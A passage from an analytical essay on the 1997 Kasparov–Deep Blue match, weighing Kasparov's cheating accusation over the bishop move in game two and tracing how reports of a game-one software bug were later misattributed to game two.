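2. A computer able to do that would not overlook a simple perpetual check.
3. Whoever was playing White did overlook one, with 45.Ra6.

Kasparov concluded that Deep Blue could not have chosen both moves. He suspected the bishop move because computers were known for grabbing pawns and calculating checks very well.

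Chess programmers reject the second step, arguing that the consequences of the bishop move lay within Deep Blue's search depth and the perpetual check lay beyond it. For a human player, seeing danger to the opponent's position and seeing danger to one's own king are closely related skills. A program can do one without the other, because a good evaluation may be enough to find a quiet move, while finding a draw by repetition requires it to calculate the line to the end.

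The disagreement is about Kasparov's figure of 20 plies, a depth Deep Blue reached only in forcing lines. Its basic search averaged about 12 plies, just too short to find the drawing line.

This answer resolves the contradiction at the core of Kasparov's argument. It does not prove that Deep Blue found the bishop move, because a team that had cheated could have given the same explanation. In 1997 Kasparov also had no way to check how deeply the machine had searched either position. Stronger evidence came later, when other engines chose the same moves.

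Move 45 is also evidence against human intervention. If a grandmaster overruled the machine on move 37, that person was presumably still watching on move 45, when White could have exchanged queens. Kasparov said in 2024 that the exchange would have won easily. A grandmaster would probably have chosen it because it was safe, even without seeing the perpetual check.

Kasparov could reply that the helper stepped in only once. That is possible, but then the missed draw is no longer evidence about the helper. It shows only that Deep Blue could make a mistake on its own, and the whole case depends on whether a computer could have found 37.Be4.

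The move may not have been so hard for people to find. Frits Fritschy, in a comment under Silver's article, called it "completely natural" for most reasonably strong players, because Black's threat to advance the e-pawn looks dangerous. He had considered playing the bishop move a turn earlier. If he is right, 37.Be4 was surprising because a computer played it, and Kasparov was wrong to say that only the world's best players could have found it.

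### Three pawns against half a pawn

In 2024, Kasparov gave a more technical version of his objection. As he remembered it, Deep Blue had scored the bishop move at +51, or about half a pawn. When he asked why it had turned down a line that won two or three pawns, IBM told him the line was too dangerous. He replied that "too dangerous is a human evaluation."

Kasparov argued that three extra pawns are worth about 300 points, so if the machine still chose a move worth 51, it must have valued Black's counterplay at roughly 250 points. He wanted to see how it had calculated that number, but he said IBM never showed him.

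The request was reasonable, but the sum assumes that White still has all three pawns at the end of the line. A chess engine scores the last position it reaches, and by then Black may have won back some of the material or found a way to prevent the loss. Later engines also lowered their scores for the queen move as they searched deeper, without human help.

IBM could probably have satisfied Kasparov with one page showing the line Deep Blue expected after the queen move, the final position and the main items in its score. The logs contain no such breakdown, so the team would have had to run the position again. Hoekenga reports that IBM gave Kasparov printouts the day after the match, but he was unhappy that they listed the lines the computer had considered without explaining why it chose one. In *Time*, Kasparov complained that he had still not received the "complete" printouts, so IBM may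 have given him only some of them.

### The denials

IBM denied that anyone had intervened during a game and said it had kept to the rules, according to The Conversation. Campbell admitted to being livid about the accusation. The team had been delighted with game two, and at the press conference afterward Benjamin praised it as "chess" rather than "computer chess", almost the same observation that had made Kasparov suspicious.

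On the day of the accusation, Tan had also announced that Deep Blue now scored Kasparov's missed line as a draw. The draw was already known, but a manager who knew that a person had chosen some of the moves in game two would have had good reason not to invite further questions about it.

Benjamin gave the fullest denial in 2015, in the comments under Silver's article. He called the affair a "total non-issue" and said he was still waiting for Kasparov to apologize. When a reader claimed that IBM had changed the values of the pieces during play, Benjamin called it "complete nonsense". He knew the program and the people very well, but Kasparov had named him as one of the four culprits, so he was also defending himself.

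Fritschy, who was not connected with IBM, thought cheating unlikely for a more cynical reason. He argued that IBM was assured of publicity and could try again the following year if the machine lost, and that a scandal would have ruined both. Chess players are not known for keeping secrets, and anyone involved could have made money by revealing this one.

Schaeffer and Plaat write that IBM's share price rose by more than $10 to a record high, and that the company valued the free publicity at $500 million. IBM therefore had a motive to cheat, as do most contest sponsors that own one of the players. That motive makes the accusation worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that a person chose any of Deep Blue's moves.

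Illescas did talk, which makes him a test of Fritschy's point. Kasparov said in 2024 that, according to Illescas, IBM had replaced the guard beside Kasparov's rest room with a Russian speaker who could follow his conversations with his assistant. Illescas had also said that Benjamin told him to analyse the opening of game six on the morning it was played. Kasparov had never played that opening position, and he wondered how the team could have known to prepare it.

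There is now more reason to doubt the second story. The interviewer, Peter Doggers, pointed out that both Hsu and Benjamin say Deep Blue's winning knight sacrifice had been in the opening book for weeks, and that Illescas had told him by email that Benjamin knew better. In any case, these are accusations of spying, which would have been a serious breach of fair play but would not explain how Deep Blue chose a move in the middle of game two. Kasparov did not quote Illescas as saying that anyone had chosen a move for the computer.

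At least one expert observed the match, the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who had built a champion chess machine of his own. Kasparov acknowledged this, but said that even Thompson could not vouch for a machine that crashed and came back. He also recalled two or three terminals connected to Deep Blue, one of them across the street. His criticism of the security is fair, but it is weaker because he did not link a crash, or one of the other terminals, to the bishop move.

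### The refused rematch

In his challenge in *Time*, Kasparov asked for ten games over 20 days, with a rest day after each game and all the money going to the winner. He also wanted an organiser other than IBM, and he wanted to see beforehand the logs of ten Deep Blue games played with his representative present. He had also asked for access to the machine's games before the 1997 match. According to his later account, IBM agreed to share only games from official competitions, and Deep Blue had not played any.

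IBM was at first noncommittal about a rematch. Tan called it "a very interesting thought" (Business Standard, 1997). A week after the match, Hoane replied, "There are a lot of great chess players" (The Spokesman-Review, *Kasparov Wants Rematch With Ibm*). By early October the company had refused. Keene (1997), in *Blue funk*, quotes an IBM spokesperson as saying that they had climbed Mount Everest and it was time to move on.

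Benjamin wrote in 2015 that IBM had nothing to gain from another match, and that what looked suspicious to some chess players was "really indifference". Deep_Port objected that a company so interested in its public image could hardly be indifferent to a charge of cheating, especially when it said the purpose of the match was science.

Deep_Port is right that IBM cared about its image, but most of the public had already heard that Deep Blue won, so a rematch could only have put that image at risk. Kasparov gave nearly the same explanation in 2024, saying that IBM could gain nothing from a business point of view and that even a drawn match would have been a disaster for it. IBM would have had this reason to refuse a rematch whether or not it had cheated, so the refusal is very weak evidence of cheating.

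Critics' frequent claim that IBM took Deep Blue apart immediately after the match appears to be exaggerated. In October Keene reported that IBM had put the machine to work analysing financial, investment and medical data. Only its general-purpose processors could have done this, because its other chips were built only for chess.

IBM may therefore have ended Deep Blue's ability to play chess by separating the processors from the chess chips, without scrapping anything. For Kasparov this was much the same as scrapping the machine, since nobody could run the disputed positions on it again. But companies ordinarily reuse expensive computers, and Benjamin gave that as the reason.

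### Hsu's offer

After IBM's refusal, Hsu left the company in October 1999 and began looking for money to build a new machine. *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* (Gasch, 1999) describes a talk that month in which Hsu asked for private backing for a chess card that would fit in a normal PC. He hoped to play Kasparov in 2001 or 2002 and thought he had a better than even chance of winning.

In an open letter in January 2000, Hsu explained why he had given up on a rematch. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000), a Malaysian chess column, summarises and quotes the letter. Hsu felt that the Deep Blue team owed Kasparov a rematch, and he had spent what he called a small personal fortune on the rights to the chess chip. Late in 1999 he wrote to Kasparov's agent, Owen Williams, to ask whether Kasparov was serious and would put his title at stake.

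Williams ruled out a title match immediately and was vague about any other kind. After many emails, Hsu asked whether he could assume Kasparov was no longer interested. Williams answered, "Gary does not want to be involved in any way." Hsu said he did not know why and that he might have caused offence somehow.

This is only Hsu's side of the correspondence, and Kasparov could have had good reasons to say no. The new machine did not exist yet, and it would have been a different computer from the one he played in 1997, so a match against it could not have shown who chose 37.Be4. But if Hsu's account is accurate, Kasparov also turned down a chance to play again, after more than two years of public challenges. In the 2024 interview, he talked about IBM's refusal but did not mention Hsu's offer.

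### What Kasparov said later

Kasparov returned to the accusation in the 2003 documentary *Game Over: Kasparov and the Machine*. According to Hoekenga, Kasparov described how a person might have helped Deep Blue, and said he had entered the match in a spirit of science and played into IBM's hands. The director, Vikram Jayanti, intercut the story with that of the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Several reviewers complained that the film made accusations without evidence.

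According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Kasparov told the *Harvard Business Review* in 2005 that IBM had "committed a crime against science". He could have been referring to IBM abandoning the project as well as to cheating.

Kasparov's view changed most clearly when he went back over the games for his memoir. In December 2016 he told the podcast host Sam Harris that he had gained respect for the Deep Blue team but now thought less of the machine's play and his own. In *Deep Thinking*, published the next year, he wrote that he had always answered "I don't know" when people asked whether Deep Blue had cheated, although he had given a much firmer answer in Makarska. He wrote that his answer was now no, but he still thought that IBM had betrayed the spirit of fair competition.

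His view of the machine changed too. In May 1997 he had called its play a possible revolution in computer science. In a *Fortune* essay, Kasparov (2017) wrote that Deep Blue played very well but did not understand chess or even know that it was playing. By 2024 he was calling it as intelligent as an alarm clock. Once he had decided that game two was not a masterpiece, he had less need to explain it by supposing that a human master had secretly helped.

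Kasparov still has some questions about the match. MIT Technology Review (2022) reported his remark that it had taken years to separate his impressions of the match from the truth. Two years later, he told Doggers in the interview that he had made peace with IBM and that the bishop move was not entirely beyond the machine's depth. But he also complained that IBM had failed to explain the move, asked again how the same machine could have missed the perpetual check, and concluded, "I say this, they say that."

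Kasparov's statements in 2026 have been about AI in general. In an interview with the *Washington Post*, which ChessBase excerpted in August, he argued that chess had turned out to be easier for machines than much of what a small child does without effort. The interview had already appeared in Greek on July 1, as Skai.gr's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026). In September, he joked in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI* (Kasparov, 2026) that he was the first knowledge worker to lose his job to a machine in the AI era.

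### A person or a bug

Kasparov's suspicion of human intervention concerned Deep Blue's bishop move in game two, while the bug reported by its designers concerned the rook move in game one. The two are easy to mistake for explanations of the same move because either could have made Deep Blue play a move that its normal search did not choose.

Evidence for one story is therefore not evidence for the other, and both could be true or both false. Finding the faulty code behind the rook move in game one would not rule out Kasparov's suspicion that a grandmaster had chosen the bishop move the next day, and a confession to that from one of the four grandmasters would not rule out the bug.

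The lack of strong evidence for human intervention does not make the bug story more likely, because an ordinary search is enough to explain the bishop move.

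## How the bug moved from game one to game two in the retelling

Hsu's 2002 memoir places the bug in game one, and Campbell has placed it there too. Versions that put it in game two began to appear in 2012, and the origin of the mistake can be traced fairly closely.

### One interview, many articles

Nate Silver's book came out in September 2012. Brad Plumer of *The Washington Post* highlighted its passage about the bug, and other outlets based their own stories on his item. One was The Verge, a technology news site, whose report survives on the news digest MacSurfer. The report put the bug in the first game and kept Campbell's caution, saying he had told Silver that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". But its opening went further, suggesting that an accidental glitch may have given Deep Blue the win.

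Hyatt quotes another news story from the time that also credited the *Post*. According to that story, the glitch may have spooked Kasparov, and "his concern turned to panic in the second game", when Deep Blue started to play more like a grandmaster. The gadget site Ubergizmo (2012) gave the most exact account, naming a rook move on the 44th turn of the first game.

These reports all go back to Campbell's interview with Silver, so they are not independent sources, although Foo also interviewed Campbell herself for her 2014 radio piece. Boyd tells the story most vividly. In his 2015 radio essay for the University of Houston, the rook move leaves Kasparov "dumbstruck", and he spends the evening wondering whether Deep Blue threw the game to confuse him or was trying to make him overconfident. Boyd lists only Silver's chapter as a source, so his essay is not separate evidence about Kasparov's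 evening.

Some readers noticed early on that the story had a stronger basis for saying the bug occurred than for linking it to Kasparov's defeat. In the forum thread where Hyatt was arguing about the bug, a member who posts as syzygy pointed out that the news story itself said "Silver speculates". Syzygy wrote that the bug had happened, but its connection with the defeat was a guess.

### A remark about the wrong move

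Finley's article for *Wired*, also from September 2012, is the earliest known version that places the bug in game two. Finley quoted the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who had told the magazine in 2001 that it was "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead" that left the opponent no hint of counterplay and sent Kasparov into a tizzy. Finley then reported that one of Deep Blue's designers now attributed the move to a bug.

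Seirawan's remark fits the bishop move in game two very well, since Deep Blue was ahead and the bishop blocked the pawn advance Kasparov needed. He cannot have meant the rook move in game one, because Deep Blue was losing then and the move did nothing to hold up Kasparov's pawns. Albert Silver (the ChessBase writer, not Nate Silver) also applies the remark to game two. Seirawan made the remark a year before Hsu's memoir came out, so he was probably not thinking about a bug.

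Finley had a grandmaster's account of a move that had unsettled Kasparov, and a book that attributed such a move to a bug. Someone who didn't have the games at hand could reasonably make the mistake of assuming that they were the same move.

*Time* repeated the mistake in February 2015. Its article *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?* says the move in game two that made Kasparov sure IBM had cheated may have been a glitch. The article cites *Wired* and NPR as its sources for the match.

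The details from NPR agree with those in Foo's programme. In both, Kasparov sighs and rubs his face during game two before abruptly walking off. Foo sometimes said "match" when she meant a single game, and once said that Kasparov "forfeited that match". *Time* describes him as walking away and "forfeiting the match", although four games remained.

Foo's programme also contained the information that would have prevented the larger mistake, but *Time* took its account of the bug from *Wired* instead. In the programme, Foo says that Campbell's explanation starts in the first game, and Kasparov's aide distinguishes the bug from the strong move that disoriented Kasparov the next day.

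The article also changed the cause. It says that Deep Blue, "faced with too many options and no clear preference", chose at random. In the version that came from Silver's book, a bug had stopped the program from selecting a move. Having many options is not a problem for a chess engine, and even if moves tie exactly, the program can keep the one it found first.

*Time* was marking the anniversary of the 1996 match, which may have influenced how it told the story of 1997. In the first game in Philadelphia, Deep Blue had given up a pawn for no obvious reason. Kasparov wrote afterwards, in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, that he could smell "a new kind of intelligence across the table". He later learned that the machine had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later. The 2015 article presents the rematch as the same story "once again", with a surprising move,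 a shaken champion and a mundane explanation that came out later. Kasparov had supplied all three elements for 1996 himself, but for 1997 *Time* had to combine his suspicion about one move with Campbell's explanation of another.

Albert Silver responded on ChessBase within days but hardly corrected the mistake. He wrote that *Time* had covered several moves, including "a bug in game one" and the game-two move that led to the accusation. This describes the match accurately, but *Time* had not mentioned a bug in game one, so his readers did not learn that the magazine had printed a wrong version.

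### Two bad 44th moves

Nate Silver's own website, FiveThirtyEight, caused more confusion. In October 2014 it released *The Man vs. The Machine*, a 17-minute film about the match. According to ChessBase, the film itself treats the two games separately. About six minutes in, Silver and others discuss Deep Blue's 44th move in game one, which Silver calls "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". The film gets to game two and its disputed 36th move more than two minutes later.

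Frederic Friedel, who wrote the ChessBase article and had been on Kasparov's team in 1997, did not endorse Silver's description. He printed John Nunn's notes and told readers to judge for themselves.

The publicity for the film was less careful. *A Documentary about the Epic Match Between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue* (World Chess, 2014) says that the story "hinges on a single move, the 44th move of the second game", a phrase that apparently came from FiveThirtyEight. The Verge had put the bug in game one two years earlier, but its item on the film refers only to "the notorious 44th move" that led to Deep Blue's victory, without naming the game. Chess.com member notmtwain quotes the item in *How a computer error helped Deep Blue beat humanity's best chess player*.

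Deep Blue's 44th move in game two was, by coincidence, also a mistake. Nunn marked the king move, 44.Kf1, with a question mark and recommended 44.Kh1 instead, because Black's attempt to draw with the queen fails when the king is in the corner. In the documentary *Game Over*, Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard also called 44.Kf1 "a terrible error". A reader who looks up the wrong reference will therefore find a bad move, followed soon afterwards by Kasparov's loss, and may think the reference is correct. But nobody on the Deep Blue team has attributed that move to a bug.

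### The versions compared

Kasparov's website has a page on the two matches, *Man vs Machine*, that puts the bug in game one. It says that the rook move puzzled him and that he attributed it to "superior intelligence", though the next sentences make clear that the phrase is Nate Silver's. Someone probably copied the text from Wikipedia, since it contains a stray "citation needed" and links to a "main article" that isn't there. It would be important evidence if Kasparov had written it, because he has denied through Greengard that the move affected him.

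| Version | Date | Game and move | Cause given | Effect claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge, on MacSurfer | Sept. 2012 | Game one | Bug, then a random fallback move | May have given Deep Blue the win |
| News story quoted by Hyatt | 2012 | Before game two | Glitch | Kasparov may have overestimated the machine |
| Finley, *Wired* | Sept. 2012 | The "refined" move of game two | Bug | Sent Kasparov into a tizzy |
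| Ubergizmo | Oct. 2012 | Game one, 44th move | Software glitch | Kasparov thought Deep Blue was playing at a higher level |
| Foo | Aug. 2014 | End of game one | Bug, random move | Campbell suspects an effect; Kasparov's aide denies it |
| World Chess | Oct. 2014 | Game two, 44th move | None | The film's story hinges on it |
| The Verge, quoted by notmtwain | Oct. 2014 | 44th move, no game named | Computer error | Led to Deep Blue's victory |
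| TIME | Feb. 2015 | The surprising move of game two | Too many options, random choice | Changed the momentum of the match |
| Boyd | Apr. 2015 | End of game one | Bug | "Clearly had an impact" |
| The Conversation | 2017 | Game one | Glitch, random move | Kasparov supposedly played too cautiously afterwards |
| *Man vs Machine* | Undated | Game one, 44th move | Alleged bug, then a fail-safe | Nate Silver proposes that it led to the loss of game two |

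Most of these versions give the right game, or at least the right order of events, but they differ more over the bug's effect. Boyd's essay has "clearly" where Campbell had "may have", while The Conversation, two years later, still calls the story speculation. The strength of the claims depended mainly on which earlier account a writer used and how much of its hedging the writer kept, so they did not simply grow stronger over time.

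### Why the merged version persists

The accurate story is awkward to tell because Kasparov's loss had several causes. In game one, Deep Blue made a bad move when it was already losing, and Kasparov may or may not have read too much into it. The next day the machine played different, better moves, and he resigned a game he could probably have drawn. Three draws followed, in some of which he had winning chances, and then he got an opening wrong. Saying that the bug produced the great move of game two makes the story simpler, because it leaves out most of these events and gives the loss a single cause.

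Another reason for the shift is that few people remember the rook move. Nunn did not even criticise it when he annotated the game in 1997. The disputed moves of game two were already famous when Silver's book appeared, because they had led Kasparov to hint at cheating in front of the press. A writer looking for the move that shook him would find those first.

The merged version also seems to settle the argument about cheating. If a bug produced the move, Kasparov was right that it was strange, and IBM was right that no grandmaster was behind it. This version makes a good ending too. A podcast description on Podbean, which links to the *Wired* article, says a weird move that psyched out Deep Blue's opponent might have been just a bug, and that it "changed computer science history".

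### What the log of the bishop move shows

Deep Blue's own record contradicts the claim that it chose the bishop move at random. Hyatt posted the log entry for 37.Be4 in the forum thread, in reply to a member who thought that two moves in game two, and not the one in game one, had unnerved Kasparov. With scores in hundredths of a pawn, it runs as follows:

| Iteration | Moves that took the lead, with scores | Time when it ended |
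|---|---|---|
| 9 | Qb6 (+53) | 9 s |
| 10 | Qb6 (+55) | 33 s |
| 11 | Qb6 (+32), then Be4 (+37) | 182 s |
| 12 | Unfinished, with Be4 still in the lead (+37) | 199 s |

Deep Blue preferred the queen move until a deeper search lowered its score, then switched to the bishop move. This is how the program was supposed to work. Hyatt ran the same position on his own program, Crafty, which made the same switch. It gave the queen move +1.13 at first, cut that to +0.51 one ply deeper, and settled on the bishop move at +0.70 in about half a minute.

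The log entry also shows that Deep Blue searched for a little over three minutes on this move, not the 14 or 15 minutes that Kasparov, Schaeffer and Plaat recalled. They were more likely remembering the pause before the pawn capture a move earlier, which Mader put at almost seven minutes.

IBM produced the log, so anyone who believes the company edited it will not accept it as evidence. But someone who suspects that IBM forged the log to hide human help has no reason to think the move was random instead. Neither the log nor the designers' testimony therefore supports the *Wired* and *Time* version, which relies on Campbell, one of the designers, who was talking about game one.

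With that mistake corrected, the story still has a bug at the end of game one and a repair that night. So the bug could have helped Deep Blue only by changing what Kasparov expected from the machine in game two the next afternoon.

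## Did the bug change the result?

According to ianb104's review of Hsu's memoir, Kasparov's team spent the whole night before game two trying to work out why Deep Blue had played the rook move instead of giving the obvious check. They concluded that it had calculated a very deep checkmate at the end of the line starting with that check. Campbell told Foo that he had also heard they stayed up analysing the move.

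### What the team made of the rook move

The conclusion was wrong, but it was a reasonable guess for people who knew chess programs. A program scores being checkmated as worse than any loss of material, so if it finds that one move leads to a forced mate against it, it will choose almost any other, even one that loses a queen. The distance to mate was worrying because John Nunn's main line after the check runs for 29 plies without reaching mate, and a program that rejected the check for this reason might have had to search further than that. Deep Blue could search some forcing lines to about 40 plies, so the team could not easily have ruled the idea out.

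Hyatt, an experienced chess programmer, had the same thought 15 years later. Before he looked up Hsu's account of the bug, he suggested that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could find, which would have meant an extremely deep search. The forum member syzygy replied that this made it easier to believe that Kasparov's team had got a false impression of the machine. This is a good point, since Hyatt wasn't under the pressure of having to play Deep Blue the next day.

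Hsu and Campbell were on the Deep Blue team, though, so they must have heard about that night from someone else. Friedel (2026) writes in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* that he was part of Kasparov's team and saw the defeat at first hand, and he was apparently the "Frederic" who analysed the missing check in 1997. So someone close to Kasparov probably did study the position.

Schaeffer and Plaat describe Kasparov as exuberant when he came down to the auditorium after game one, and write that Deep Blue had played exactly as he expected. The Independent reported that the machine appeared to be no match for him. But these accounts either describe the mood before the team's long night or come from people who knew nothing about it.

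Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich are more useful here, because they write as "we" from inside Kasparov's camp. After game two, the contrast with game one bothered them. In game one, Deep Blue had played in the "materialistic and tactical" style they were used to seeing from computers. They even wondered whether IBM had made the machine play in its old style on the first day to set them up.

This does not quite contradict the story about the deep mate, since a tactical machine should be good at calculating a mate. But it suggests that the rook move had not changed the team's general picture of their opponent, whereas game two did.

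### Campbell's theory and Kasparov's denial

Nate Silver claims that the rook move damaged Kasparov's confidence in general. Campbell's theory is only about Kasparov's failure to look for the draw in game two, and Campbell told Foo that "we'll never know" unless Kasparov said so himself.

Kasparov told Foo, through his aide Mig Greengard, that the move "had no impact on his subsequent play". Greengard said the shock came a day later, in game two. Kasparov thought he had computers figured out and set the kind of trap they always fell for, but Deep Blue instead played something very strong. After that, Greengard said, Kasparov no longer knew whether he could trick the machine, or whether it made mistakes at all.

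Campbell's account is good evidence that the bug occurred, but poor evidence of what Kasparov was thinking. He had some reason to favour the theory, because Kasparov had accused his team of cheating and the theory offered an innocent explanation for Kasparov's behaviour. But it also means a malfunction deserves part of the credit for his machine's victory, which he had no reason to want.

Greengard's statement is really Kasparov's account, given 17 years after the match. Foo says in 2014 that Greengard had been Kasparov's aide for 14 years, so he took the job about three years after the match and was not describing something he had seen. Kasparov is proud and might not want to admit that a software fault had fooled him. He could also be sincere but mistaken, since people are not very good at identifying what influenced them.

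Kasparov's statements from May 1997 are better evidence, because nobody had yet suggested that a bug had beaten him and he had nothing to deny. He wrote in *Time* that his strategy "worked perfectly in Game 1" but never again. At the press conference after game six, according to Seirawan's *1997 Rematch*, he called game two crucial, said its moves were beyond his understanding, and said "I was scared." This agrees with the denial in 2014.

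The 2024 interview *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue* offers slight evidence that the rook move had not haunted Kasparov for years. The interviewer, Peter Doggers, told him that Hsu had attributed the missed draw in game two to a bug, another version of the familiar mix-up. This was a natural place to mention the rook move, but Kasparov neither brought it up nor corrected Doggers. He complained instead that "somehow all these bugs work in their favor".

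### Why Kasparov did not look for the draw

Kasparov's resignation in game two is the only point where the bug could have lost him a definite half-point. His explanation is close to Campbell's. He told Doggers that he would have played the drawing move, 45...Qe3, against a human, but he assumed that the machine could not have missed it. So he did overestimate Deep Blue, and the disagreement is about why.

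The bishop move, 37.Be4, gave Kasparov evidence that the machine understood positions like a grandmaster. The rook move, as his team read it, was evidence that the machine never miscalculated a forced line. That second belief, if he held it, is the one that matters when a player is deciding whether to try for a perpetual check. This is a better argument for Campbell's theory than the one Campbell gave on the radio.

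Kasparov hardly needed the rook move to believe that the computer calculated almost perfectly, because chess players had thought of computers that way for years. As Greengard put it, a human opponent might have made a mistake, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". Kasparov had also just spent an afternoon being slowly squeezed by a machine that seemed to stop every idea he had. At most, the rook move probably strengthened an assumption he already held when he came to New York.

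Hyatt accepted that the bug existed but called its link to the result "idle speculation". Syzygy, who had argued with him about nearly everything else, also thought it silly to blame the bug for Kasparov's defeat, but found it plausible that the bug contributed to the resignation. This is hard to refute or test because nobody can know whether Kasparov would have tried 45...Qe3 after an ordinary end to game one.

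### The three draws

If the rook move left Kasparov in awe of Deep Blue, his later games might show signs of it. His openings did look strange. He began game three with 1.d3, a very modest first move, and in game four he chose an opening he had never played in a tournament.

But Kasparov had adopted this policy before the match, so a move at the end of game one cannot explain it. In game one none of his pieces crossed the middle of the board, and he won. Nunn, in *(36) Comp Deep Blue*, comments on the second move of game four that Kasparov "sticks to his anti-computer opening strategy". Kasparov told Doggers that he had wanted to play from far back, more like Tigran Petrosian, a former world champion famous for caution, than like himself.

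Kasparov did more than defend. He gave up a pawn in game three and another in game four, and he remembers having the initiative in all three draws.

In game three Kasparov built a dominating position, but the queens were exchanged soon after the pawn sacrifice and he never had a serious winning chance. Game four was a bigger disappointment. Deep Blue played without a plan, and Kasparov got a large advantage with the black pieces. Then, short of time, he exchanged into an ending with two rooks on each side that looked winning, but Deep Blue held the draw. Schaeffer and Plaat report that later analysis found at least one win he had missed.

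Kasparov's reaction surprised them more than the miss did. When asked about it in the auditorium, he quietly conceded that he might have missed some wins, and he didn't seem to care much. He had seemed supremely confident after game one and angry after game three. Now, with the score level, they felt that "in his mind it was already over".

Hyatt dates the change the same way, saying that Kasparov was all grin after game one but had stopped grinning after game two. The timing fits Greengard's account better than Nate Silver's, but not decisively, because the rook move came only a day before the resignation and a worry that began overnight might not have shown until game two went wrong.

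Kasparov had another chance in game five. After Deep Blue's 43rd move, each side had a rook and a knight, and Kasparov had two pawns on the g-file that he hoped to promote. He moved his knight to f4, and Deep Blue advanced its king and forced a draw by perpetual check with the rook. Albert Silver, using the engine Komodo 8, found that Kasparov should first have given check with 44.Rg7+. Komodo first scored this at +1.17, but the scores rose as Silver followed the continuations further, ending between +2.5 and +5.2 in the lines he printed.

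This miss doesn't need a psychological explanation. Komodo examined almost two billion positions to reach its first score. Nunn, annotating the game at leisure, saw that the moment was critical and suggested a rook move, but didn't find the right continuation. Deep Blue predicted a different knight move. Albert Silver himself says it would be unfair to demand such precision from Kasparov.

The draw may have done more harm than the missed win. Hartston thought game five was the one that "really stifled Kasparov's spirit", because Deep Blue had escaped with such remarkable play. Kasparov said at the final press conference that he had told his trainers after the game that the match was over, though the score was 2½–2½.

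### The seventh move of game six

Kasparov had Black in the last game and chose the Caro-Kann Defence, a solid opening that he rarely played. By move seven, Deep Blue had a knight on g5, near Kasparov's king. The usual plan was to bring out a bishop with 7...Bd6 and attack the knight with ...h6 a move later. Kasparov instead played 7...h6 immediately. This allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice the knight for a pawn with 8.Nxe6, which it did.

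Kasparov then made things worse. Seirawan, who played the Caro-Kann himself, writes that Black has to take the knight immediately and hope the extra piece will eventually count. Kasparov instead played 8...Qe7, which kept his queen in the way of his other pieces. White had won every game in Seirawan's database in which Black played that move. Kasparov resigned after White's 19th move, and Seirawan thought even the resignation was premature.

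There are two explanations for 7...h6. One is that Kasparov mixed up the order of his moves and fell into a known trap, as Seirawan, Hartston, and Schaeffer and Plaat all thought. Their best evidence was Seirawan's account that Kasparov looked as if lightning had hit him, and then put his head in his hands.

Kasparov says he allowed the knight sacrifice on purpose. In an account quoted in ChessBase's *what is garry up to* (January 2018), he says he knew the sacrifice was very strong. But he expected the computer to retreat its knight to e4, because machines did not give up a piece for a pawn without a concrete return, and he didn't think IBM's grandmasters had put the sacrifice in the opening book. "To my horror", he says, Deep Blue took on e6 immediately.

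Kasparov's expression doesn't show which explanation is right, since he would have looked much the same after losing a gamble as after noticing a blunder. A deliberate gamble is less embarrassing for a world champion, and he did not offer that explanation in 1997. But ianb104's review shows that people were already considering it by 2002. The reviewer adds that other programs of the time, including the 1996 Deep Blue, would very possibly have lost with White after ...h6. If so, the gamble was risky but not absurd.

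A story that Doggers put to Kasparov makes the bet more believable. Malcolm Pein, an international master, recalled that Kasparov's team was convinced Deep Blue took its opening moves from ChessGenius, a popular commercial program. Pein told them he was certain they were wrong, but they asked him to buy a copy anyway. Kasparov did not remember the program's name but did remember advice of this kind from Friedel. He said the position after 7...h6 had come up there, with the knight going back to e4.

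Kasparov seems more likely to have made a deliberate bet than a slip, though he was very tired. He also told Doggers, "I don't know why I did it."

A bet of this kind fits poorly with the bug theory, because it makes sense only if Kasparov still expected Deep Blue to behave like an ordinary computer. If he believed it could see a mate far beyond human calculation, he should have been more afraid of a sacrifice against his own king. If 7...h6 was a slip, the bug might have contributed by weakening his confidence, but the resignation in game two, the escape in game five, or exhaustion might also have contributed. Hyatt called it "really a stretch" to trace a mix-up in game six back to a strange move in game one.

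### Illescas and the opening book

Miguel Illescas told the magazine *New in Chess* in 2009 that IBM's team had worked on this line of the Caro-Kann on the morning of the game. Kasparov found this suspicious. According to ChessBase's *The Sunday treat*, he said he had never played the opening before and never played it again.

Illescas has since deferred to Joel Benjamin, who puts the preparation weeks earlier. But even if Illescas was right the first time, the team could have prepared the line without a spy. The game scores on the Chessprogramming wiki show that in game four, four days earlier, Kasparov had answered 1.e4 with 1...c6, the first move of the Caro-Kann, and switched to a different opening only on his second move. Any competent team would have checked its Caro-Kann lines before facing him with White again. The line was also standard theory, and Seirawan says it had appeared in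 thousands of games up to White's seventh move.

In either version, a person had chosen the sacrifice in advance, as the rules allowed. Deep Blue's search therefore did not produce the decisive move of the last game, and a fault in the search could not have caused it.

### The score without the bug

If the rook move was the reason Kasparov resigned game two, and he would otherwise have drawn it, the match would have ended 3–3 with every other result unchanged. The table compares this with his other missed chances.

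| Change to the actual results | Kasparov | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2½ | 3½ |
| Draw in game two | 3 | 3 |
| Win in game four | 3 | 3 |
| Win in game five | 3 | 3 |
| Draw in game six | 3 | 3 |
| Draw in game two and win in game five | 3½ | 2½ |
| Wins in games four and five | 3½ | 2½ |

Any one of the four chances would have saved Kasparov from losing the match, but he needed two of them to win it. Campbell's theory could therefore explain at most why he lost instead of tying. For the bug to have kept him from winning, it would have to account for a second lost half-point, and the case for that is much weaker.

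The other results might have changed too. With a draw in game two, Kasparov would have led 3–2 before the last game and needed only a draw to win the match. He might then have chosen a different opening, or at least played 7...Bd6. He might also have played games three to five less ambitiously and lost one of them. The table therefore indicates how close the match was, but it doesn't predict how the match would have ended without the bug.

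IBM might have been content with a tie. Kasparov says that, according to Illescas, the team had strict orders to offer a draw at move 20 of game six, because in 1996 it had turned down Kasparov's offer in game five and then lost. Kasparov resigned after White's 19th move, before any such offer was due. If that account is right, a quiet opening might have been enough for a 3–3 tie.

### Other reasons for the defeat

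Several other things worked against Kasparov, and all of them were in place before Deep Blue played the rook move.

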